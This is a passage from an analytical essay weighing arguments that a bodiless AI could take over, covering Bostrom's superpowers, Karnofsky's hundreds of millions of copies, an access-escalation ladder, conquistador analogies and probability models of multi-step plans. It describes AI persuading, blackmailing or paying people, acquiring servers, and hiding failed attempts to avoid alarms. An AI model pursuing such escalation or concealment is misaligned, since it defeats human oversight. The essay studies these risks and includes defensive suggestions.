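Copies of an AI would probably share the same motives, so either all of them would attack or none would, and they could carry out plans that need thousands of workers. Karnofsky has argued that sheer numbers would be enough for AIs to defeat humanity. If he is right, it is badly wrong to count the copies as one extra actor.

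The argument also leaves out effectors that don't exist yet. Sotos includes "new inventions" in his chart of threats, as the only threat that needs a superintelligence. He says that an AI could end civilisation without them if people had left existing weapons unguarded. That is a fair point about ending civilisation, but running the world is a different outcome, and nobody on the present list can do it. If N is zero, the first actor to gain the ability changes the situation completely. So even if every number in the argument were right, it would have very little bearing on claims 3 and 4, which concern a decisive advantage and power beyond any earlier kind.

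Sotos's practical advice holds up better than his title. He recommends assuming the worst about whoever is in control and limiting what the effectors can do. He praises the safeguards on American nuclear weapons, but points out that food, water and energy systems are connected to the internet without similar protection. Such safeguards would help against both people and AIs. They don't require neglecting work on AI itself, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) rejects the idea that people have to choose between AI safety and other priorities.

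### Whether more intelligence finds more

The argument so far assumes that a superintelligence would be very good at solving problems. Kruel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, questioned how much the extra intelligence would achieve. He compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away than the last, so a more intelligent AI might not make discoveries any faster.

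This matters for self-improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement makes an AI twice as fast at research. If each improvement also needs three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as much, they take 12, 9 and about 7 months, and an endless series of improvements would fit into four years, though some other limit would presumably stop it first. Kruel didn't estimate how much each improvement would speed up research or how much harder the next one would be, so his argument shows only that an intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed.

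Kruel also thought that an AI would depend on slow feedback from the world. Learning to persuade people requires trying things and seeing how they react, and an AI confined to a computer can't make them react faster. He asked why no program had yet taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, so he was wrong to doubt that machines could learn this way. But the case fits his point about feedback quite well, because a chess program can quickly play millions of games against itself, and an AI can't practise running a factory or gaining a stranger's trust in the same way.

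Hardware is another limit. An AI that needed better chips to improve itself would have to get them from existing factories, through people who might become suspicious, using only the intelligence it had before the improvement.

The best reply came from a reader of his post, who pointed out that an AI can be dangerous without improving itself. Even if each gain in intelligence helps less than the last, an AI could use the world's huge number of existing processors to work far faster than people and in many places at once. This avoids the searchlight problem. But the danger would then come from speed and numbers rather than great intelligence, and the AI would still need access to all those processors.

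### What holds progress up

A more everyday objection is that thinking is rarely what holds progress up. Physicists wait for time on an accelerator, engineers wait for parts, and everyone waits for funding. There are far more physicists now than in the early twentieth century, but great theories don't arrive correspondingly faster. Intelligence may rarely decide who gets power, either. A king might choose the cleverest of his sons as his heir, but thousands of his subjects are probably cleverer and are never considered. Constantin defends part of this view in *Rethinking AI*. She doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She once thought industrial robots trained with AI weren't going to happen, but she has changed her mind.

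Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes the objection precise. If a fraction x of a project's time goes on things other than thinking, even instant thinking can't make the project more than 1/x times as fast. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years are trials, instant thinking would make development at most 1.7 times as fast. In mathematics x is close to zero, so the law barely limits the speedup for work such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, which needs no laboratory.

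The weakness in this calculation is that x can change. A better researcher may find a quicker experiment, or realise that the slow one is unnecessary. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes this case for biology, his former field. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks that if there were many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

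That figure is a guess, and the evidence for it relies on hindsight. We can see now that someone could have developed CRISPR sooner, but it is much harder to count the ideas that looked equally promising and led nowhere. Still, CRISPR is a good counterexample to the claim that experiments are always the bottleneck, because for much of that time the missing step was an idea.

Amodei doesn't think that intelligence can do everything, either. He compares it to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use once there are no more planes for them to fly, and lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

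- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
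- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even good ideas, and an AI that respects people will accept some of this delay.
- **Physical law.** Nothing can travel faster than light, and computers need a minimum amount of energy for each bit they erase.

He expects these limits to hold an AI back a lot at first and less over time. For example, an AI that lacked data might help people build a bigger accelerator. The laws of physics are the only absolute limit. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than many people imagine, since the other limits would still apply.

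The first limit is the same delay that Sotos hoped defenders could use, but it also slows the defenders, who have to wait for factories and experiments too. The important difference is that people already own the factories, laboratories and armies, while an AI without hands would start with none of them.

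## The argument that words and many copies are enough

An AI without a body might still act in the physical world by getting people to act for it, since people run factories and armies largely by reading and sending messages. One account of how it could do this assumes that the AI would be so much better than people at persuading, planning and making money that it could get whatever it needed from them. The other assumes an AI that is no more capable than a skilled person but runs in hundreds of millions of copies.

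### Six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument from ability in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. None of them requires a body, but each depends on something outside the AI. The last column of the table below adds these requirements to Bostrom's list.

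| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Compute, and time for training and tests |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Information about what opponents are doing |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping control | People who read its messages |
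| Hacking | Stealing hardware and money, and escaping control | A network connection and flaws in other people's software |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories and factories, for anything beyond a design |
| Economic productivity | Making money to pay for the rest | Customers, and somewhere to keep the money |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with all six superpowers would therefore have a decisive advantage almost by definition, so the important question is how it would get them. Bostrom says it could use some skills to gain others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. In his takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It then plans in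 secret, and acts openly only after that. The AI needs no body at the start, but it does have to improve itself a great deal. An AI that stayed at human level would have no superpowers in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom also argued that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small difference in mental ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much larger increases in brain size before humans evolved brought no such power, a point similar to Carlsmith's remark about chimpanzees and mice. The objection is weaker against an AI that starts with human language and science, because it would already be past whatever threshold people crossed.

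Power that depends on other people's cooperation can also disappear if they stop cooperating. One reader of the summary worried about an AI that traded shares well enough to collect much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting that happen.

### What a fast mind could learn from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the case for superior ability in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average person is somewhat cleverer than on ours, astronomers see stars change brightness, one star each second. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which encode a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have worked out a good deal about the senders' universe, which has more dimensions than ours.

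People eventually conclude that they live in a computer simulation and that the senders, who run it, are slow and not very bright. They study the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk the senders into giving them internet access. Then they pay an unsuspecting stranger to do a small job that gives them their own machines in the senders' world. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people in the simulation. Yudkowsky puts the reader in the AI's position and the senders in humanity's.

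Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data limits what an AI can learn. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis among others. However, thinking of a theory is much easier than confirming it, and Einstein's and Newton's theories predict almost exactly the same fall.

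He also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. This seems the more important limit on power. No amount of thinking about an apple will reveal a stranger's password or what a particular guard does at midnight. Today's models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, so they have far more information about human beings in general than the people in the story had about the senders, but they still need to get information about the particular people and organisations in their way.

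The rest of the argument concerns speed, and Yudkowsky is very generous with it in the story. Half a billion years in three days is about 60 billion times human speed. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, three days would give an AI about ten months of thinking, which is enough to plan carefully but not to reinvent physics. Even with half a billion years, the people in the story can't do anything physical until a stranger does a job for them. Yudkowsky also wrote the senders so that they never suspect anything.

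### Asking, paying and tricking people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of superintelligence. They discuss how an AI could act without hands in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page on the book's website. Like Amodei, they expect that an AI could pay people, manipulate them or take over robots, and they think that poor software now limits robots more than poor hardware does. They add that an AI could blackmail its users or ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their gangs from prison.

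The prison comparison shows that a person in a cell can give orders that others will carry out. But a crime boss usually builds the organisation before going to prison, and its members know what happens to people who disobey. An AI would often have to start with strangers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples involving real AI systems. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Neither system was trying to do this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a smart AI that did try could achieve much more. That is plausible, but power is the ability to bring about effects you intend, and these were unintended. The people involved also did very little, perhaps making a complaint or wasting an evening. Renting a building for an unknown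 client, or breaking the law for one, is a much bigger step, and experiments on persuasion are a better guide to how far people will go.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, answer the objection that "AI has no body" more cautiously. They treat a body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. A robot body can give an AI more options, but an AI can have serious consequences without one. They cite two research systems from 2023: ReAct, which combined a model's written reasoning with actions in a test environment, and Toolformer, which taught a model to call other programs and use the results. They add that these systems do not show that AI can act without restriction or run critical infrastructure reliably. Agents have become much more capable since 2023, but their physical effects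 still depend on which actions their connections allow.

This reply refutes the claim that an AI without a body can't affect the physical world. A more careful sceptic could still say that such an AI depends on other people or companies at every physical step, and that any of them may refuse, take too long or become suspicious. Sienicki and Sienicki's framework is consistent with this objection, since it describes an AI's effective power as depending on its abilities, its autonomy, its resources, the authority people have given it, and its coordination with others. They don't estimate how much each factor matters, but an AI could clearly have great abilities and very little of the other four.

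### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky dropped the assumption of superior ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and estimated how many copies there would be. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough compute to run a very large number of copies.

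The estimate draws on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036. It counts compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations:

Compute to train the AI: 10³⁰ FLOP

Compute to run one copy: 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

If training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies throughout the following year. That is about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age, more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. They might all have the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders. He concludes that such a population would threaten civilisation if it were trying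 to disempower humanity and came anywhere near humanity in size, even if the copies were no more intelligent than people.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP. If the growth continued, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come around 2030 rather than 2036.

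The sooner strong AI arrives, and the less compute it takes to train, the fewer copies there are likely to be at first. If a training run the size of Grok 4's had been enough to produce a human-level AI, Karnofsky's division would give about 160,000 copies, the population of a medium-sized city.

His figure for the computation needed to run the AI looks reasonable and perhaps a little high. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that running OpenAI's GPT-5 took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a word or part of one). The model typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Together, these figures give 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second of human work, so Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range.

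Epoch AI estimated on this basis that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of a model's tokens equal an hour of human thought. The estimate covers only the tasks that AI could do at the time.

A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many AI agents the whole world could run at once. The estimate starts from production of the special memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33 to 171 million agents running the best current models. An agent can work all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees.

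| Compute counted | Date of estimate | Size of the AI population |
|---|---|---|
| One training run in about 2036 | 2022 | About 300 million copies for a year |
| OpenAI's computers | October 2025 | Equivalent of about 7 million workers |
| 6% of one leading company's compute at the end of 2027 | 2025 | About 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed |
| AI chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2027, with the best models | October 2026 | 33 to 171 million agents |
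| The same chips, with a cheaper model | October 2026 | About 1.9 billion agents |

The third row comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes large efficiency gains and describes superintelligent copies. Other forecasters also expect large numbers. *Counting AGIs*, a collection of such estimates, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human equivalents, which would soon work at more than ten times human speed.

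Several hundred million AI workers are therefore no longer a distant prospect, if only hours of work matter. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But the number of agents is a poor guide to what they can do, and not all of today's agents match skilled people. Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it use more compute on each one. The first AI to match the best experts may do so only by using a great deal of compute, in which case there would be far fewer copies of it than of an ordinary model.

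### A population on another planet

Karnofsky suggests imagining a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would find that alarming, even though none of them could physically touch anything here. He thinks we should be just as worried about a large population of AIs without bodies.

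The comparison helps anyone who thinks a mind on a computer can't be a threat, but it isn't exact. The people on the other planet would have their own power stations, which nobody on Earth could turn off, while AIs run on servers that companies own, using electricity that somebody else supplies. On the other hand, we would presumably distrust every message from a hostile planet, but people already give AIs their passwords and ask them to write software.

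Karnofsky accepts that the ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to get around it by acquiring property, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily help, because anyone who can rent enough compute can run many more. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". He says all this is speculative and only an example.

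Sienicki and Sienicki explain that switching off an AI requires somebody to notice the problem, find the machines responsible, have the authority to stop them, and be able to do without them afterwards. A hospital or bank that had handed its main systems to an AI might have the authority to switch it off but be unable to operate without it. This is a good reason to keep a working alternative to any AI that runs something essential. Switching an AI off should be easiest early on, when it runs in few places and little depends on it.

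The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is its assumption that the AIs would cooperate against people. He states this assumption openly, because he is asking only whether such an attack could succeed. Copies of one model may well share motives, though models from rival companies have less in common. But even copies of one model work for different users under different instructions, and a company can assign some of them to watch the others.

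Karnofsky's answer to the objection that defenders will have AI too also depends on this assumption. He argues that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't help, because what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. That comparison would be very different if half of the AIs stayed loyal to their owners. Compute is also spread fairly widely for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that much of it lies outside the top AI companies, though Anthropic and OpenAI might use a much larger share within a few years.

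*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three views. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first developer of superintelligence to control it and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect the AI to escape human control. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of our work without enabling anyone to prevail over all others. The three groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people can control it, and hardly at all about whether it has a body.

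### From narrow access to wider access

An AI would have to use the access it had to get more, whether it relied on ability or on numbers. billjackson7's "recursive privilege escalation hypothesis" holds that an arbitrarily intelligent agent with a narrow connection to the world can generally widen that connection, then use the wider one to widen it again, and so on.

An agent can widen its connection by getting more out of its existing signals or by adding equipment. Getting more out of existing signals may take only cleverness, up to the capacity of the channel. For example, an AI with a video feed might recover speech from tiny vibrations in the picture. Adding equipment requires a physical change, which an AI without a body has to persuade somebody to make. As billjackson7 notes, the person might agree because the change is useful to them. This may be the easiest route, because companies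 already have good commercial reasons to connect their AIs to more tools.

The hypothesis doesn't cover an AI that uses the access it already has to achieve something large, such as by emailing a design to a company that then builds it. It also concerns an arbitrarily intelligent agent, so it could be true of a superintelligence and false of a human-level strong AI. But many copies of a less intelligent AI could make up for some of their failures by trying more often.

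What an AI needs depends on the level of access it is trying to reach.

| Step | What it needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| From sealed off to a few readers | A person who decides to read the output | Nobody looks |
| From a few readers to the public | A willing reader, or a company that releases the model | Readers keep the text to themselves |
| From text to commands that computers execute | A person who connects the model to tools, or a weakness in its software | Limited permissions, or a repair to the software |
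| From commands to machines that move matter | Money to hire people or buy equipment, or a badly protected machine, and time for delivery | A supplier asks questions, a bank freezes the account, or somebody notices during the wait |

Somebody else has to take the first step, since a sealed-off AI can do nothing. After that, each step may make others easier. For example, an AI that can run commands can earn money, which makes it easier to find people willing to help.

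### How the odds multiply

A plan that needs every one of its steps to work is less likely to succeed than any single step. If there are n steps, and each has probability p of working once the earlier ones have worked, the probability that the whole plan works is

P = pⁿ

With five steps and an even chance at each, P is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each step has an 80% chance, P rises to 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. People who disagree slightly about each step can therefore disagree widely about whether the plan would succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. For instance, a test in which a model finds a software flaw shows very little about whether it could hire people without anyone noticing.

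Detailed scenarios can mislead readers because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but cannot make it more probable. This applies to Yudkowsky's story, Karnofsky's headquarters scenario, and a sceptic's story about how people would foil the plan. But a low probability for one scenario doesn't make the general outcome improbable, because there may be many other ways to reach it.

More attempts raise the odds again. If m copies each try the five-step plan independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

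1 − (1 − P)ᵐ

With P at 3%, ten copies have a 27% chance and a hundred have a 96% chance. Repeating single steps helps even more. An AI that can try each step up to three times has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance at each one. It has a 51% chance of completing all five, compared with 9% if it had three attempts in total and had to restart the plan after every failure. Defenders therefore gain a lot if a failed step sends the AI back to the beginning.

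Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one model would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. If there is a 50% chance that some defence stops every copy, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies succeeds falls from 96% to 48%, and even a million copies can't raise it above 50%.

Failures can also alert people. Suppose that each failed attempt at the whole plan has a probability d of causing an alarm that ends all further attempts, and that the AI otherwise keeps trying. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

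P / (P + (1 − P) × d)

| Chance that a failure ends all further attempts | Chance of eventual success, with P at 3% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

In the middle row, doubling P raises the AI's chance from 24% to 40%. Halving d raises it to 39%, so becoming twice as good at hiding its failures would help the AI about as much as becoming twice as likely to succeed.

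## Historical cases of intelligence and power

Nobody has seen a strong AI compete with humanity, so both sides of the dispute look for parallels in history. The usual examples are the rise of the human species, the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century, and the spread of farming and industry. Intelligence played some part in all of them, but so did other factors, only some of which would apply to an AI.

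### Humans and other species

People decide what happens to chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are stronger. A common argument is that this is presumably because people are more intelligent, so an AI more intelligent than people might one day decide what happens to us. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He agrees that abilities such as planning, learning and communicating are central to human control of the environment, but adds that people use them with the help of inherited culture and technology. He also points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build an AI.

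In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), published by the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that individual intelligence isn't the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people made discoveries and passed them on, and because banks, messaging and trade let huge numbers of people work together.

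The history of our species supports Grace on this. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without farms or cities, so brains alone can't explain the later growth in human power. Clever people can also fail without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

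Still, no amount of teaching would enable a chimpanzee to run a bank, because culture only helps a mind that can absorb it. Language models already learn from much of what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and coordinating. She is less sure about knowledge that people pick up by living in a society, or that is built into things like factories.

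Her stronger point is that large projects need many people, even when some of them are exceptionally clever. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. So we shouldn't expect one AI that is somewhat smarter than a person to build better weapons than a whole society can. This is a good objection to stories about a lone AI genius, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which would amount to a society themselves.

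Grace also applies the usual argument for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. One exception was the East India Company, which had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. Carlsmith notes that corporations depend on human abilities and values, and that a company made up entirely of AIs would not have those limits.

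### Small expeditions against empires

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Each began with a small group of Europeans far from home.

| Commander | Europeans | What else helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies at the siege; smallpox |
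| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Civil war, an epidemic and local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Better ships, local allies and reinforcements from Portugal |

Cortés faced an Aztec empire of several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlán drove him out in 1520 and killed many of his men, but he returned the next year and took the city.

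Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the reason. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience with unfamiliar societies, and he infers that an AI might need only a similar edge. In one version of his scenario, the AIs need no robots because they only give advice, which is text. People with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

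In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. He cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He added that most Africans had immunity to these diseases, and that Europeans couldn't conquer their societies until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo replied that if an empire outnumbers its attackers 10,000 to one and then loses 90% of its people, it still outnumbers them 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that such an empire also loses its officials, its chain of command and its harvests, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. That seems right, but in Mexico the timing supports Kokotajlo's argument, because smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and found allies.

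In Peru the epidemic came before Pizarro, and accounts differ on how much it explains. Barnett quotes Jared Diamond, who blamed smallpox for the Inca civil war because it killed the emperor and his heir. According to a review in World History Encyclopedia, R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* attributes the war to unstable successions and dates it to before the Spaniards and their diseases arrived. Archaeology's *Chronology of the Conquest* (1999) lists weapons, horses, the capture of the emperor Atahuallpa, civil war and local allies as factors in the conquest, and gives disease the largest role in holding the region afterwards.

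Allies may matter even more than disease. Fewer than 1% of the attackers at Tenochtitlán in 1521 were Spaniards, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*. Most were Nahuas, many of them former subjects of the Aztecs. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, tens of thousands of these allies went home and returned only when the city was close to falling. Even after the city surrendered, Mexico was "very far from being under the control" of the thousand Spaniards there, and they and their allies fought on for another 26 years. The veterans who called their victory astonishing were promoting themselves.

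The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that it supplied food, a refuge and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Its leaders had reason to expect much better terms than Spain eventually imposed, because the victorious powers they knew took taxes and left local government and religion alone. People who help an AI in return for some advantage could make the same kind of mistake, since they would have little experience of what it does once it no longer needs them.

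Europeans in Asia were weaker than Kokotajlo's account of Albuquerque suggests. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that European expeditions lacked the new tactics and large armies that supposedly explain their success, and that they did well by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. Times Higher Education's review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* notes that European trading rights in Asia and Africa depended largely on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires. Albuquerque did take the port of Goa in 1510 from a larger force with 200 cannon. But Kokotajlo is wrong that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. In March of that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which he wanted because it controlled the entrance to the Red Sea.

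In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. This is the most useful part of the comparison, because an AI could also start small and exploit existing rivalries. However, Pizarro's men seized Atahuallpa themselves, while an AI that only writes text would have to find somebody willing to take such physical action.

### Power through words

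Some people have gained power with hardly any force of their own. The friar Girolamo Savonarola held no government office, but his sermons made him the most influential man in Florence for several years after the Medici family fled in 1494. He relied on a pulpit, a religious order and a party of supporters in the city's government. In 1497 the pope excommunicated him, his supporters lost influence, and a year later the government hanged him and burned his body.

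After the emperor outlawed Martin Luther in 1521, Luther spent most of a year hidden in a castle, where he translated the New Testament into German. His writings still reached a large public because printers could sell them, and he stayed alive because the ruler of Saxony protected him. A century earlier in Prague, Jan Hus had made some similar criticisms of the Church. Hus had no printing press and no protector at the council that tried him, and the authorities burned him at the stake in 1415. His words still had a large effect, and his followers later fought off several crusades, but he was no longer alive to direct them.

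The closest parallel to a boxed AI may be a prisoner. Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in a Turkish prison since 1999. In February 2025 he called on the PKK to disband after four decades of armed conflict, in a one-page statement that visiting politicians read out for him. In May the party announced that it would. His case suggests that a short text can have a large effect, but Öcalan had led the PKK for about twenty years before his capture, and the Turkish government let the message out because it also wanted the PKK to disband.

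These people needed an audience, and those who lasted also needed someone able to protect them or carry their messages. An AI with a popular chatbot already has a much larger audience than Savonarola did. But it has no organization like the PKK, whose members had reasons to obey one man in particular.

### Intelligence among people

The cleverest people on the whole don't run the world, though one might expect them to if intelligence brought power. Grace points out that Mensa, the society for people with high test scores, isn't a major force. Elected politicians score only somewhat above average. She very roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

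Psychologists usually find a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and income, and one of about 0.2 to 0.3 between test scores and leadership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people. With a correlation of 0.2, someone with that IQ would on average be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above the mean for income. If income followed a bell curve, that would put the person ahead of about 66% of the population, a modest advantage.

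Extending this line to an AI would be a mistake. On the same calculation, a mind ten standard deviations above average would be richer than about 98% of people, but there is no reason to trust that figure, because the data included nobody like that. They also included nobody who could think a hundred times faster than others or work in a million places at once. The people in such studies also share the same technology. People's running speed has very little to do with how far they travel in a year, because nearly everyone uses cars and trains, but we can't infer from this how much difference a faster vehicle would make.

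Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to mean much. The gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 Elo points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, so crossing the human range took about four decades.

The example shows that the human range can be wide, but it also counts against her main point. The Elo formula predicts the weaker player's average score in a game as

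1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. At 2,000 points that comes to about 1 in 100,000. Skill decides nearly everything in chess because both players start with the same pieces and nobody else can join in. In business and politics, people start with very different amounts of money, status and support, and those who are losing can look for help. The correlation with income therefore measures how much intelligence matters under present rules, among people who mostly obey them.

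### Tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from history in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. Hanson observed that people use tools to improve other tools. Sometimes a few kinds of tool improve one another in a cycle, and progress speeds up for a while. These bursts usually fizzle out, and by his count no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

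Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to build better ones, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart came closest to doing this in real life. In 1962 he proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information leaks. Farming and industry made some groups richer than others, but rivals could copy their methods, so no single inventor came close to owning the world.

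Yudkowsky replied that farming set too low a standard. He preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, which did let one species take over. He argued that AI differed from Engelbart's case mainly in recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He also expected rival AI projects with different values to share their discoveries less readily than Engelbart would share the computer mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would build on their early successes any more than human teams with good tools would.

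Yudkowsky is right that a computer mouse lets a researcher edit text faster without changing the researcher's brain, whereas better AI can improve the researcher itself. History contains no earlier case of this, so the size of the effect has to be determined from measurements and models of research feedback. Hanson's point about leaks is less reassuring than it sounds, because those with a lead can do a great deal of harm before others catch up. Industry did spread, but slowly enough to give Europeans a real technological advantage between 1800 and 1950, according to the Times Higher Education review.

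### The expeditions that failed

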